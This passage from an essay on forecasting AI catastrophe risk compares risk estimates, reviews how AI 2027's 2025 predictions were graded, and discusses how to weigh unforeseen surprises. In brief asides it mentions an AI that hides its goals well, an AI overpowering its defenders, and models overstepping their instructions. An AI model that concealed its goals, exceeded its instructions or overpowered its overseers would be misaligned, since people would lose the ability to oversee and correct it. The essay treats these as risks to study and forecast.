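The long period also matters because small annual risks accumulate. If oversight had a one in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in 3,000 years would be about 95 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate covers only the years up to 2070. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not the loss of political control alone. So although both works mention a figure of 5 per cent, they aren't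 estimating the same thing.

### A forecast with dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to consider, even if each one is unlikely.

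Detail also makes a forecast easier to check. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on the things it could measure was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. Some did better than others:

| Prediction | Outcome |
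|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI's was $500 billion in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, and the score depends on how it combined them. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, and the median 84 per cent. It chose to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. However, this method gave the lowest of the three scores, and the project published the other two.

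If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the rise to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, so it moves this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The project writes down a detailed path, later checks whether events are following it, and adjusts the forecast.

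This is a good way to test a claim about speed, but a pessimist's most important claim is about what a superintelligence would want, which the 65 per cent figure does not measure. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong. The objection is too strong, because tests can reveal some bad behaviour before it does much harm, but it is right about an AI that hides its goals well.

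Forecasters who agree on what will happen may still disagree about what it would show. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of someone who expects AI's test scores to rise quickly but thinks human-level AI is still far off, because he considers the scores a poor guide to how close it is. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company that Barnett and colleagues run. Forecasters therefore need to say in advance how likely a high score is and what it would mean.

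People who doubt *AI 2027* can also commit themselves to predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) says that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself. It was published in advance because claiming to have been right at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count otherwise. People will probably argue about what counts as "scary" or "meaningfully", but they will at least have a published prediction to judge. An optimist could make a similar prediction about restraint, for example that the next generation of models will overstep their instructions less often even without extra safety training.

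### Leaving room for surprises

One objection to all six rules is that they favour futures we can already describe. It is much easier to assign probabilities to the steps of a familiar story than to something nobody has thought of, and the worst dangers may be ones nobody has imagined.

A risk estimate can leave out even dangers that people have thought of. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how many smaller harms from AI might gradually weaken political and economic institutions until some further shock made society collapse. No AI would have to overpower anyone, so an estimate would miss this danger if it only multiplied the chance that an AI could overpower its defenders by the chance that its goals were bad. Carlsmith similarly acknowledges that disaster could happen even if one of his premises were false, so he would add a percentage point or two to his 5 per cent estimate.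 He also worries that his whole picture is "a very specific way things could go", and suspects that visions of this sort usually turn out to be wrong.

The rules don't require anyone to ignore surprises, though. A forecaster can set aside some probability for them, as long as he says how much and treats good and bad surprises alike. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that something nobody has described will decide our future, and that otherwise the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If half of the possible surprises are catastrophic, the total risk is

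$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14$$

If only one in twenty surprises from superintelligence would be catastrophic, a surprise carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. A guess about surprises can therefore affect the overall estimate of risk more than careful reasoning about familiar dangers does. A pessimist who assumes that most surprises would be disasters needs to give a reason, and so does an optimist who assumes that something unforeseen will save us.
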